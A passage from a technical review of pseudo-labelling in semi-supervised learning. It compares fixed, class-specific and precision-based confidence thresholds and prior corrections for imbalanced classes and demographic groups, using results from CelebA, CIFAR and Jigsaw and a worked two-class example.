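| Labelled images only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| With pseudo-labels, fixed threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| With pseudo-labels, group thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

With a fixed threshold, pseudo-labels raised accuracy on the three larger groups and lowered it by 0.9 points on blond men. This drop is weak evidence of harm. When Nam and colleagues doubled the number of labels, pseudo-labels with a fixed threshold raised accuracy on blond men from 70.4% to 76.4%, and group thresholds raised it to 83.6%.

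In the test with 5% of the labels, group thresholds raised accuracy on blond men by 7.9 points over the fixed threshold but lowered it by 8.9, 3.6 and 5.7 points on the other groups. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy falls from 93.7% to 87.6%, below the 89.7% reached without pseudo-labels.

Group thresholds also lower precision. At these rates, the predictor that uses them would recognise 686 of the 906 blond men but also label 1,113 blond women as men. Only 38% of the images in its "blond men" group would show men, compared with 72% under the fixed threshold. Group DRO can still benefit from such a group because men are only 5.6% of all blond images, so giving extra weight to a group that is 38% men increases the weight on blond men.

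The final classifiers performed well. Their worst-group accuracies were:

| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 72.6% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| SSA, 5% of the validation set | 86.7% | 87.1% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| SSA, whole validation set | 89.8% | 89.0% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO, true groups for all images | 88.5% | 89.2% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

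With under a thousand gender labels, SSA came within two points of Group DRO with true groups on CelebA. Its average accuracy was 92.8%, about three points lower than with ordinary training. Nam and colleagues don't report the final classifier's accuracy when the gender predictor uses a fixed threshold. Much of the improvement may come from Group DRO, which might do nearly as well with the other predictors' labels.

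SSA also guards against confirmation bias by having each predictor label only images it did not train on. When Nam and colleagues dropped this separation, accuracy on blond men fell from 75.7% to 71.7% with 5% of the validation labels and from 83.6% to 76.3% with 10%. On Waterbirds, the separation made little difference.

Later studies suggest that the quality of the inferred groups matters. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) labelled speakers with an existing gender detector, which reduced the gap between groups in true-positive rate (recall) by 28.8% and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used an automatic method called SpRAy, and the inferred groups were much worse. In the worst case, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to a minority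 group had the right attribute. Corrections based on SpRAy's groups were usually weaker than those based on the true groups.

Self-training may also be avoidable at this stage. For medical images, *SpurCon* (2026) averages the features of a few expert-chosen examples for each value of the attribute and uses these averages to infer the attribute of new images. No predictor trains on its own labels, so early mistakes cannot reinforce themselves.

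### When labelled and unlabelled data have different proportions

Nam and colleagues also applied their threshold rule to ordinary classes. They trained on CIFAR-10 with imbalanced labelled images and a balanced unlabelled set, so the labelled data gave a misleading picture of how common each class was. Accuracy on balanced test data was:

| Labelled images in largest class | Imbalance ratio of labelled data | FixMatch | Adaptive thresholds |
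| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100 | 65.6% | 86.1% |
| 500 | 50 | 68.3% | 87.4% |
| 100 | 50 | 56.4% | 83.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 69.1% | 86.5% |

DARP and CReST, which correct the pseudo-labels or the sampling, reached at most 79.7%. A network trained with true labels for all the images reached about 94%.

In the first setting, the geometric mean of the ten class recalls was 26.8% for FixMatch and 85.7% with adaptive thresholds. Very low recall on even one class lowers this measure sharply, so FixMatch must have done very badly on at least one.

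These gains are large, but the test favours the method because the unlabelled classes were equal in size, so taking equal numbers from each reproduced the true class proportions. In a pool with 4,000 images of one class and 40 of another, applying the same rule would mean discarding nearly all of the larger class or accepting many wrong labels for the smaller one.

A mismatch in proportions can also affect groups within a class. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a strong pre-trained model that learns from the pseudo-labels of a weaker one. The weaker model trains on labelled data in which the minority group has a share $\eta_\ell$, then labels new data in which the share is $\eta_u$. In their mathematical model, the strong model always outperforms the weaker one if the shares are equal and there are enough pseudo-labels.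 As $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows, this advantage tends to shrink and can disappear even with unlimited pseudo-labels.

One proposed remedy is to let the strong model learn from the pseudo-labels, then train it again on the examples about which it is most confident. This improved results across ten pairs of models on Waterbirds and other datasets with spurious correlations, without any group labels. The improvement seems at odds with the CelebA results on abstention.

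One possible explanation is that the filter uses the strong model's confidence, not the teacher's. According to Jones and colleagues' theorem, filtering by confidence can improve a group's labels if the model is already right about most of that group. Liu and colleagues also used a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy, so the improvement may not come from the filter alone.

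### Unequal gains in groups of equal size

Semi-supervised learning can help some groups more than others even if all groups are the same size. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, argue that the main cause is the model's accuracy on each group before self-training begins. A group that the model already classifies well gets better pseudo-labels and so gains more from them.

They derive an upper bound on the error after semi-supervised learning:

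$$\text{error}\;\le\;\bar\eta'\,\frac{N_U}{N}\;+\;P(\tilde Y\ne\tilde Y^*)\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

The first term is the error of the model trained only on labelled data, $\bar\eta'$, times the unlabelled share of the examples, where $N_U$ is the number of unlabelled examples and $N$ is the total number of examples. The second term measures how uncertain the pseudo-labels are and is zero for hard labels. The third term shrinks as the amount of data grows. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

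Suppose a group has 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled examples, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Using all 10,000 examples reduces the last term by 6.4 percentage points, from 0.094 to 0.030. Wrong pseudo-labels add nine-tenths of the initial error. By this comparison, the group benefits if its initial error is below about 7% and suffers if it is higher.

That cut-off is too pessimistic for real systems, since FixMatch improved on CIFAR-10 classifiers that started with error rates above 40%. The derivation compares two upper bounds, and the actual errors may be much lower. It also assumes that the model labels the data only once, whereas most methods update their labels repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues describe their assumption as a worst case.

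To compare groups in practice, they propose the benefit ratio:

$$\text{benefit ratio}=\frac{a_{\text{semi}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{baseline}}$ is a group's accuracy after training on the labelled data only, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is its accuracy after semi-supervised learning, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is its accuracy when all the data have true labels. The ratio is the fraction of the possible improvement that the group receives. In a hypothetical case with three groups:

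| Group | Baseline | Semi-supervised | Ideal | Benefit ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 88% | 90% | 0.8 |
| B | 50% | 54% | 70% | 0.2 |
| C | 50% | 48% | 70% | −0.1 |

Group C has a negative ratio because semi-supervised learning made its accuracy worse.

On several image and text datasets with classes of equal size, classes with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. Chance errors in the baseline probably don't explain this, because a baseline that is too high by chance lowers the ratio as long as accuracy stays below the ideal. That would create the opposite pattern.

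The disparities also appeared within classes. Zhu and colleagues trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy on the 100 narrower ones, five in each broad category. Some of the narrower categories had negative benefit ratios.

The disparities appeared with MixMatch, which has no confidence threshold, and with UDA and MixText. Zhu and colleagues add that groups with low initial accuracy do not always get worse, and that repeated relabelling may reduce the disparity.

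Their demographic test used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people have marked as toxic or not. They grouped the comments by this label and by the race of the people mentioned. "Balanced" means that they equalised the groups in both the labelled and unlabelled data. The benefit ratios, in per cent, were:

| Group | Comments in original data | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Balanced, 400 labels | Balanced, 800 labels |
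| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic, Asian | 466 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Toxic, Black | 1,673 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Toxic, Latin | 282 | 28.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Toxic, white | 3,254 | −9.6 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 633 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Non-toxic, Black | 1,879 | −8.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Non-toxic, Latin | 511 | −13.8 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Non-toxic, white | 2,652 | 29.5 | −7.4 | 20.0 |
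| Standard deviation | | 19.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |

Three groups lost accuracy in the unbalanced data, and one still did after balancing. With 800 labels, all eight groups benefited, and their ratios were closer together. Group size explains little here. The largest group, toxic comments that mention white people, had a negative ratio in the unbalanced data, while the smallest group had one of the highest ratios.

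The ratios for individual groups are probably noisy, because with balanced data each group had only about 142 test comments out of 1,419. Many of the ratios are also simple fractions. For example, −7.4% is −2/27, which would result if semi-supervised learning got two fewer comments right and training with all the labels got 27 more right. The fall in the standard deviation is better evidence. In a further experiment, raising the labels per group from 25 to 150 cut the standard deviation of accuracy across the race groups from 29.6 to 6.9 points.

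### Balanced selection and fairness penalties

Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, tested balanced selection directly on a network that classifies faces as male or female. Gender is the class here, so this is not a hidden-group problem like CelebA's, but the groups are demographic. The initial network recognised 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women in a test set of mostly East Asian faces. The researchers then used FixMatch to train it on photographs from FairFace, a racially balanced collection that is 53% male, without using FairFace's labels. In the balanced version, they kept equal numbers of images labelled male and female:

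| Threshold | Selection | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | All that pass | 96.2% | 57.7% | 76.9% |
| 0.6 | Balanced | 91.1% | 70.0% | 80.1% |
| 0.9 | All that pass | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| 0.9 | Balanced | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |

Balancing helped women substantially and also improved overall performance. With the fixed threshold and no balancing, women's accuracy still rose from 48.6% to 54.1%, so the threshold did not make the initial bias worse, but it left most of the gap in place.

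When the unlabelled data came from a subset of East Asian women, balancing lowered women's accuracy from 74.6% to 44.1% at a threshold of 0.9. If the pool contains only women, every "male" pseudo-label is wrong, so a rule that requires equal numbers of each label makes half of the training labels wrong. Selecting equal numbers makes sense only if the true proportions are fairly close to equal.

Even then the results varied. When Dong and colleagues used a version of FairFace with equal numbers of men and women, balanced selection at 0.9 gave only 61.3% accuracy on women, although the full collection is already nearly balanced. The equal version had half as many images, which may explain some of the difference, but a single comparison is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

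Another approach adds a penalty to the loss when the model's average predictions differ between groups. Liang and Li (2026), in *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL*, found that this penalty can interfere with a confidence threshold. The easiest way to equalise the groups is to give everyone similar predictions, which are often uncertain. If a model gives every person a 0.5 probability of a high income, it incurs no penalty, but no prediction reaches the 0.95 threshold. The unlabelled data then contribute nothing to training, so they cannot help the model recover.

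Liang and Li observed this on the Adult census dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Under a very strong penalty, only about 2% of the pseudo-labels passed the threshold. They had designed the test to provoke such failures by having the model predict 23 outputs at once and applying the penalty to all of them.

A weaker penalty reduced the gap between the sexes in predicted income from 0.279 to 0.082, but it still lowered the F1 score for income substantially, from 0.675 to 0.485. Liang and Li then adjusted the penalty during training according to several signals, including how many pseudo-labels were passing the threshold. With this change, the F1 score was 0.693 and the gap was 0.146, about half its original size.

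## Setting a different threshold for each class

Lowering FixMatch's threshold for every class does not reliably help minority classes. Several methods therefore lower it only for some classes, much like the group thresholds for CelebA. Because the true classes of the unlabelled examples are unknown, each method decides which classes need a lower threshold using something it can measure, such as the number of confident pseudo-labels a class receives.

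### FlexMatch: counting confident labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, would ideally multiply the threshold by the model's accuracy on each class. A class with 60% accuracy would then get a threshold of 0.57 instead of 0.95. But that requires held-out labelled examples, which are scarce, and a new test at every training step, which is slow. They count confident labels instead:

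$$\tau(c)=\beta(c)\times 0.95,\qquad \beta(c)=\frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma(c')}$$

Here $\sigma(c)$ is the number of unlabelled examples that the model assigns to class $c$ with a confidence above 0.95. If 4,000 cats, 3,000 dogs and 1,000 wolves pass 0.95, the thresholds become 0.95, 0.71 and 0.24. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\beta$ with $\beta/(2-\beta)$, which lowers the dog and wolf thresholds to 0.57 and 0.14.

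Early in training, the counts are unreliable because the model may put most examples into one class by chance. During this warm-up period, FlexMatch divides each class's count by the number of examples that have never passed 0.95, instead of by the largest class's count. The warm-up lasts as long as those examples outnumber the largest class's count. All thresholds therefore start near zero, and nearly every label passes at first.

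The method assumes that a low count means the model has learned a class badly. Zhang and colleagues note that this holds when the classes in the unlabelled data are about equal in size. In an imbalanced pool, a class may have a low count only because it is rare.

Their test errors show large gains when labels are scarce and large losses on SVHN, the collection of house numbers:

| Dataset | Labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
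| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 4.86% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.20% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

The CIFAR classes are equal in size, whereas *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) describes SVHN as heavily imbalanced. The method's worse results on SVHN are therefore what we would expect if it mistakes rare digits for badly learned ones. SVHN is also easy for FixMatch, so lower thresholds may have added mostly errors.

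### FreeMatch: following the model's confidence

FreeMatch has no preset threshold. As Wang and colleagues define it, the overall threshold is a running average of the model's confidence on unlabelled examples:

$$\tau_t=\lambda\,\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{average confidence in the current batch})$$

With $\lambda=0.999$, for example, a threshold of 0.60 and a batch average confidence of 0.70 give a new threshold of 0.6001. The threshold starts low and rises as the model becomes more confident. For each class, FreeMatch then multiplies this threshold by the ratio of the class's average predicted probability to the largest such average. A class with an average probability of 0.05 gets half the threshold of one with 0.10.

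This rule also treats rare classes as badly learned, because a rare class has a low average probability even in a perfect model. Cheng and colleagues point out that FreeMatch also adds a loss term that encourages varied predictions, so its results do not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, FreeMatch had an error rate of 4.90% on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, against 8.27% for FixMatch. On CIFAR-100, FreeMatch had an error rate of 49.18%, against 53.43% for FixMatch. FreeMatch did worse on SVHN with ten labels per class, at 4.23% against 2.05%.

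FlexMatch and FreeMatch both update their thresholds while the model is still learning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SST* that this lets an immature model's mistakes reinforce themselves. Their method trains a model fully, sets the thresholds once, labels the data and trains again. It sets each class's threshold by averaging the predicted probabilities for that class that are above a cut-off such as 0.5, then multiplying by a constant. SST reached an average error of 22.74% on CIFAR-100, against 28.71% for FreeMatch, and took about 3 GPU hours instead of 240. The comparison is between whole training procedures, so we cannot tell how much the timing of the updates contributed.

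### Adsh: the same fraction of each class

Adsh, the method that Guo and Li proposed for imbalanced data, accepts the same fraction of predictions from every class. It works as follows:

1. Sort the unlabelled examples by predicted class and then by confidence.
2. Apply a threshold of 0.95 to the largest class and record the fraction of its predictions that pass.
3. For every other class, set the threshold at which the same fraction passes.

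If 70% of the predicted dogs pass 0.95, Adsh keeps the most confident 70% of the predicted wolves, even if their confidence is low. This assumes that these predictions are good enough to train on. The method also requires knowing which class is the largest.

Guo and Li tested Adsh on CIFAR-10 at imbalance ratios of 50, 100 and 150, with two amounts of labelled data. Adsh was more accurate than FixMatch in all six cases, by 1.9 to 5.0 percentage points. At a ratio of 100 with 1,500 labelled images in the largest class, accuracy was 71.5% with FixMatch and 76.5% with Adsh.

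A later comparison in *Learning Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment for Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller benefit in that setting, where Adsh, FlexMatch and FreeMatch were all within a point of FixMatch's accuracy. When the largest class had only 500 labelled images, these three methods were 5.2 to 6.2 points more accurate than FixMatch.

### More minority labels, more wrong ones

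In the two-class example, FlexMatch's linear rule divides the 60 confident minority labels by the 6,695 confident majority labels. This gives $\beta = 0.009$, so the minority threshold falls to 0.0085. With two classes, confidence in the predicted class is never below 0.5, so the rule accepts all 622 points that the classifier labels as minority.

FreeMatch's overall threshold would be 0.93, because a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Its minority threshold would be a ninth of that, or 0.10, which also accepts all 622 points.

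Adsh accepts the 71.4% of majority predictions that pass 0.95, so it also accepts the most confident 71.4% of the 622 minority predictions, or 444. This puts the minority threshold at about 0.63.

| Rule | Minority labels accepted | Minority precision | Minority share of all labels | Wrong labels overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed 0.95 | 60 | 97% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Adsh | 444 | 81% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
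| FreeMatch | 622 | 74% | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| FlexMatch | 622 | 74% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

Lowering the minority threshold adds progressively less reliable labels. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.63 adds 384 minority labels, of which 79% are correct. Removing it adds another 178, of which only 56% are correct.

The additional labels also make the labelled minority points more representative of their class. The correctly labelled minority points have an average $x$ of −2.0 under Adsh and −1.9 under FlexMatch, compared with −3.0 under a fixed threshold. The true centre is −1.

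The minority share under Adsh is 6.2%, the same as with no threshold. Taking the same fraction of each predicted class preserves the proportions of the predictions, so Adsh removes the skew that the threshold adds but not the classifier's own. Guo and Li also describe a version for cases where the true proportions are known. In this example, it would need 744 minority labels, a ninth of the majority number, but the classifier predicts only 622. The other 122 would have to go to points to which the classifier assigns a higher majority probability.

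FlexMatch goes slightly further because it keeps a strict threshold for the majority class but removes the threshold for the minority class. This slows the drift between rounds but does not stop it. If each new model learns its prior only from the selected labels, the minority share falls to 8.5%, 7.4% and then 6.5% over three rounds, whereas it reaches zero with a fixed threshold.

### The case for using precision

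In the June 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues argue that FlexMatch, FreeMatch and Adsh all base their thresholds on the wrong quantity. There are two ways to calculate the accuracy of a set of pseudo-labels:

$$P(\text{label correct})=\sum_j \text{precision}_j\times P(\text{label}=j)=\sum_j \text{recall}_j\times P(\text{true class}=j)$$

We can count how often the model predicts each class, but not how often each class truly occurs in unlabelled data. Li and colleagues conclude that thresholds should depend on precision. In their view, the existing rules estimate recall and lower the threshold where it is low, on the assumption that low recall goes with high precision. That assumption holds in only two of four cases:

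| Recall | Precision | Suitable threshold | FlexMatch's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | High | High |
| Low | High | Low | Low |
| High | High | Low | High |
| Low | Low | High | Low |

They illustrate all four with artificial data shaped like two crescents. FlexMatch discards good labels when recall and precision are both high, and admits many wrong ones when both are low. They report that minority classes often have high recall and high precision. Wei and colleagues found that FixMatch had low recall and high precision on small classes, a case that FlexMatch handles well.

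The claim that these rules estimate recall is only partly convincing. Li and colleagues treat the average confidence of the examples assigned to a class as an estimate of its recall, but in a calibrated model this average equals precision. For the minority labels in the two-class example, the average is 74%, while recall is 46%. Their stronger evidence comes from an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, where a real network's average confidence showed no clear relation to each class's precision. If confidence is unreliable, precision has to be measured on labelled data.

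Their method, SEVAL, trains on half the labelled examples and uses the other half to find the threshold at which each class reaches a target precision. If a class already meets the target without a threshold, SEVAL accepts all its pseudo-labels. The thresholds start at 0.95 and change gradually during training. A second training run then uses all the labelled examples and the sequence of thresholds recorded in the first run.

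Even without its corrections to the model's scores, SEVAL was 3.0 points more accurate than FlexMatch on imbalanced CIFAR-10, but only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100. Final accuracy hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the number of held-out images per class from 10 to 500. Ten images are too few to distinguish a precision of 95% from one of 90%, so the method may not need very accurate thresholds.

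### Does equal precision restore balance?

Li and colleagues justify a common precision target with a budget argument. Suppose that training can use exactly $M$ pseudo-labels and that we want as many of them as possible to be correct:

$$\max_{\tau}\sum_c A(\tau_c)\,S(\tau_c)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_c S(\tau_c)=M$$

$S(\tau_c)$ is the number of labels that class $c$ contributes at threshold $\tau_c$, and $A(\tau_c)$ is their precision. At the best solution, replacing a label from one class with a label from another cannot increase the number of correct labels. The labels at the threshold must therefore be equally reliable in every class. Li and colleagues then use a smoothness approximation to conclude that average precision should be the same for every class.

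In a calibrated model, a label that just meets a threshold of 0.95 has a 95% chance of being correct, whatever its class. Without the approximation, the solution is therefore the same threshold for every class, as in FixMatch. In the two-class example, equalising average precision while accepting the same total number of labels would reduce the minority labels from 60 to about 24.

The budget argument is based on the number of correct labels and ignores the mix of classes. Li and colleagues support it with a bound on the trained model's error that includes a term proportional to $1/(1-2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of wrong labels. Raising $\rho$ from 5% to 20% increases this factor from 1.11 to 1.67. The bound has no separate term for selection skew, so the argument doesn't address the effect of an unrepresentative selection.

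In the two-class example, a precision target of 95% for each class lowers the majority threshold to 0.60, which admits about 9,200 labels, but lowers the minority threshold only to 0.90, which admits about 119. The minority class then makes up 1.3% of the admitted labels, only slightly above its 0.9% share under a fixed threshold of 0.95.

SEVAL gives a much better balance because it corrects for imbalance in the held-out data when it calculates precision, weighting the examples so that every class counts equally. In the example, the weighted precision of the minority labels is 96% without any threshold, so all 622 pass. The majority labels have a weighted precision of only 65%, so their threshold rises to 0.98 and about 4,860 pass. Minority labels then make up 11% of the selection, slightly more than their true share.

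The drawback is that 26% of those minority labels are wrong in the real pool. The weighting restores the balance by removing the effect of the class prior from the precision estimate.

### Combining accuracy with class shares

Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, set thresholds from two measurements. They study segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Their threshold for class $c$ is

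$$\tau_c=\tau_0-0.1\,(1-A_c)+0.05\left(\frac{P^u_c}{P^l_c}-1\right)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the basic threshold and $A_c$ is the model's accuracy on labelled pixels of the class. $P^u_c$ is the class's share of the predictions on unlabelled images, and $P^l_c$ is its true share of the labelled pixels. The threshold falls for classes that the model recognises badly or predicts too rarely, and rises for those it predicts too often. Guo and colleagues add the comparison of shares because a model can be confident in a class while predicting it far too often.

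Suppose $\tau_0$ is 0.95, accuracy on a class is 60%, and the class makes up 4% of the labelled pixels but only 2% of the predictions. The threshold becomes $0.95-0.04-0.025$, or 0.885.

This corrects much less than FlexMatch does. In the two-class example, the minority threshold would fall to 0.88 and admit 149 labels, 94% of them correct. Minority labels would still be only 2.2% of the selection.

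Guo and colleagues tested the rule on images from sonar and underwater cameras and on street scenes in bad weather. In one analysis with labels for 2% of the images, the results for rare classes were:

| Threshold | Recall, rare classes | Precision, rare classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Adjusted for accuracy | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Adjusted for class shares | 76.3% | 79.7% |
| Adjusted for both | 86.4% | 84.0% |

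Recall and precision both rose, whereas lowering the threshold in the two-class example raised recall and reduced precision. The example applies several thresholds to the same classifier, while Guo and colleagues trained a new network with each rule. A network that receives more useful minority labels can learn to recognise the class better, so it may improve on both measures.

Before the adjustment, the filter rejected 17.8% of pixels from rare classes and 9.5% from common ones. With the new thresholds, it rejected about 10.4% of each. In a separate experiment, combining image noise with class imbalance raised the rejection rate for rare classes by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. Class frequency is therefore not the only reason rare objects fail the threshold.

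The overall results are less clear. The overlap between predicted and true regions, the main score in segmentation studies, rose from 50.0% to 73.9% for rare classes and from 72.8% to 75.4% for common ones. But the score for all classes was 61.9%, lower than either group's final score. Either some classes belong to neither group and scored much worse, or the averages are not directly comparable.

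### Judging labels by more than confidence

The other approach is to change what the filter measures. CoVar, the method of Liu and colleagues, considers how the model distributes the remaining probability as well as its confidence in the top class. If there are $K$ classes and the confidence is $p$, the variance of the remaining probabilities is

$$v=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne \text{top}}\left(p_k-\frac{1-p}{K-1}\right)^2$$

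Suppose a model gives a picture probabilities of 0.80 for dog, 0.18 for wolf and 0.01 for each of two other animals. For another picture, it gives 0.80 for dog and spreads the rest evenly over the other three. The variance of the three non-dog probabilities is 0.0064 for the first picture and zero for the second. CoVar treats the second label as more reliable because no other class stands out. It penalises variance more heavily as confidence increases.

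CoVar then divides the predictions into a more reliable and a less reliable group, without a hand-set confidence threshold, and gives each example a weight. Liu and colleagues added CoVar to an existing method, SimPLE, and reduced its error on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class from 5.89% to 4.81%. On SVHN with ten labels per class, the error fell from 3.13% to 2.12%, close to FixMatch's 2.05% and well below FlexMatch's 3.63%.

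Liu and colleagues argue that their method reduces the bias towards common classes without needing to know the class shares. However, the main classification tests use the standard versions of these datasets, so they are weak evidence about severe imbalance. The method might also penalise a rare class that resembles one common class. For example, a wolf picture with probabilities of 0.60 for wolf and 0.38 for dog has low confidence and high variance among the remaining probabilities. With two classes, only one probability remains, so the variance is always zero and the method adds no information beyond confidence.

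Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, keep the usual filter and try to recover useful examples from those it rejects. They divided each example's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class, so a value near 1 means the example is close to a boundary. Halfway through FixMatch's training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, this ratio averaged 1.01 for rejected examples and 0.57 for accepted ones. The filter had removed many of the examples that could help the model learn the boundaries between classes.

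Their method trains a small second network to propose a new soft label for each rejected example and to score its usefulness. The method makes a trial update to the classifier with the new labels, then checks whether this reduces the loss on labelled and confidently labelled examples. The main classifier trains only on the rejected examples with the highest scores. This reduced the error in all 30 combinations of method and dataset, by 1.5 percentage points on average.

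The improvement depends on changing the labels. With FreeMatch on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, the errors were:

| Treatment of rejected examples | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 38.1% |
| Reuse selected examples with their original labels | 38.3% |
| Correct the labels, choose examples at random | 36.6% |
| Correct the labels, choose examples by score | 34.9% |

Lowering FlexMatch's basic threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 also did little. In a test on examples near boundaries, it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 34.2%, while the full method reached 46.1%. Many rejected labels are wrong, as in the two-class example, so accepting more of them unchanged helps little.

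Jiang and colleagues do not separate common from rare classes in their main results. Correction may be harder for a rare class, because the examples used to check each trial update would mostly come from common classes.

### When the labelled data have different proportions

The methods need different information about the unlabelled data. FlexMatch's counts measure learning only if the classes are similar in size, and FreeMatch's averages have the same limitation. Adsh requires the largest class to be identified. Guo, Huang and Li's rule needs the labelled and unlabelled data to have similar class shares. SEVAL does not need the unlabelled class shares, but its labelled examples must be typical of each class. CoVar does not need class shares either. Jiang and colleagues' method needs labelled and confident examples that are reliable enough to test its corrections.

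The reversed version of the two-class example, in which the class that is rare in the labelled data makes up 90% of the unlabelled points, shows what can go wrong:

| Rule | Labels accepted | Share given to the class that is now common (true share 90%) | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed 0.95 | 2,021 | 26% | 38% |
| Adsh | 2,566 | 42% | 30% |
| FlexMatch with warm-up | 10,000 | 42% | 49% |
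| SEVAL's thresholds, weighted precision | 4,956 | 84% | 5% |

FlexMatch accepts every label here because of its warm-up rule. Only 2,021 points pass 0.95, so the rule divides each class's count by the number of unused points, 7,979, which lowers both thresholds below 0.5. SEVAL's thresholds do much better because the weighting corrects for the misleading class shares in the labelled data.

Li and colleagues tested such a mismatch using ten labelled CIFAR-10 images per class and unlabelled data with an imbalance ratio of 100. FixMatch reached 65.3% accuracy and FreeMatch 58.4%. With four labelled images per class, FreeMatch did better, reaching 50.7% against FixMatch's 44.7%.

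## Correcting the predictions, the sampling or the classifier

Class-specific thresholds determine which labels pass, but they don't change the labels. In the two-class example, the classifier gives 539 of the 1,000 minority points the majority label, and no threshold can correct those labels. Some methods therefore adjust the predictions before applying the threshold. Others take more pseudo-labels from rare classes than from common ones, or train a classifier that treats the classes more evenly.

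### Subtracting the class prior

Logit adjustment comes from supervised learning on imbalanced data. It subtracts the log of each class's prior from the class's raw score, or logit:

$$\tilde z_c=z_c-\lambda\log\pi_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the score for class $c$, $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With nine dogs to each wolf and $\lambda=1$, the adjustment subtracts log 9, or about 2.20, from the log-odds of "dog" over "wolf".

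In the two-class example, the log-odds become $2x$ instead of $2x+\log 9$. The boundary between the labels moves from −1.10 to 0, the best position for a balanced test set. With the threshold still at 0.95, the selection changes as follows:

| | No correction | Logit adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority labels selected | 6,695 | 2,872 |
| Minority labels selected | 60 | 379 |
| Minority precision | 97% | 84% |
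| Minority share of selected labels | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Wrong labels among those selected | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The adjusted classifier selects 3,251 labels in total, less than half as many as before, because majority points now need as much evidence as minority points.

With two classes, class-specific thresholds can select the same points as a correction to the scores. Applying thresholds of 0.68 for minority labels and 0.994 for majority labels to the original confidences picks the same 3,251 points. This may be why the two corrections Li and colleagues tested, one to the thresholds and one to the scores, mostly recovered the same loss.

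The threshold still matters after the adjustment. Without the threshold, the adjusted classifier gives 2,269 points the minority label, and only 37% of those labels are right. The adjustment lowers accuracy on the pool from 93% to 84% because the new boundary suits balanced test data, and the pool is imbalanced.

### Steering the average prediction

Distribution alignment compares the model's average prediction with a target. Wei and colleagues write it as

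$$\tilde q=\text{Normalize}\!\left(q\,\frac{p(y)}{\tilde p(y)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the prediction for one example, $p(y)$ holds the class shares in the labelled data, and $\tilde p(y)$ is a running average of the model's predictions on unlabelled data. "Normalize" rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the predictions average 95% dog and 5% wolf, but the labelled data are 90% dog and 10% wolf. A prediction of 0.80 dog and 0.20 wolf then becomes 0.65 and 0.35.

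Distribution alignment does not change the predictions of a calibrated model, because their average already matches the target. In the first round of the two-class example, it would leave the selection at 60 minority labels. It does slow the drift in later rounds. If the second model learns its prior only from the selected labels, it gives the minority class an average probability of 2.2%. Aligning its predictions to 10% raises the number of selected minority labels from about 2 to about 21.

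*Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* proposes DARP, which also works towards a target distribution. DARP adjusts many pseudo-labels together by solving a convex optimisation problem, where any local optimum is also the global one.

DebiasPL, the correction by Wang and colleagues, needs no target. It keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the predictions and subtracts its log from the scores:

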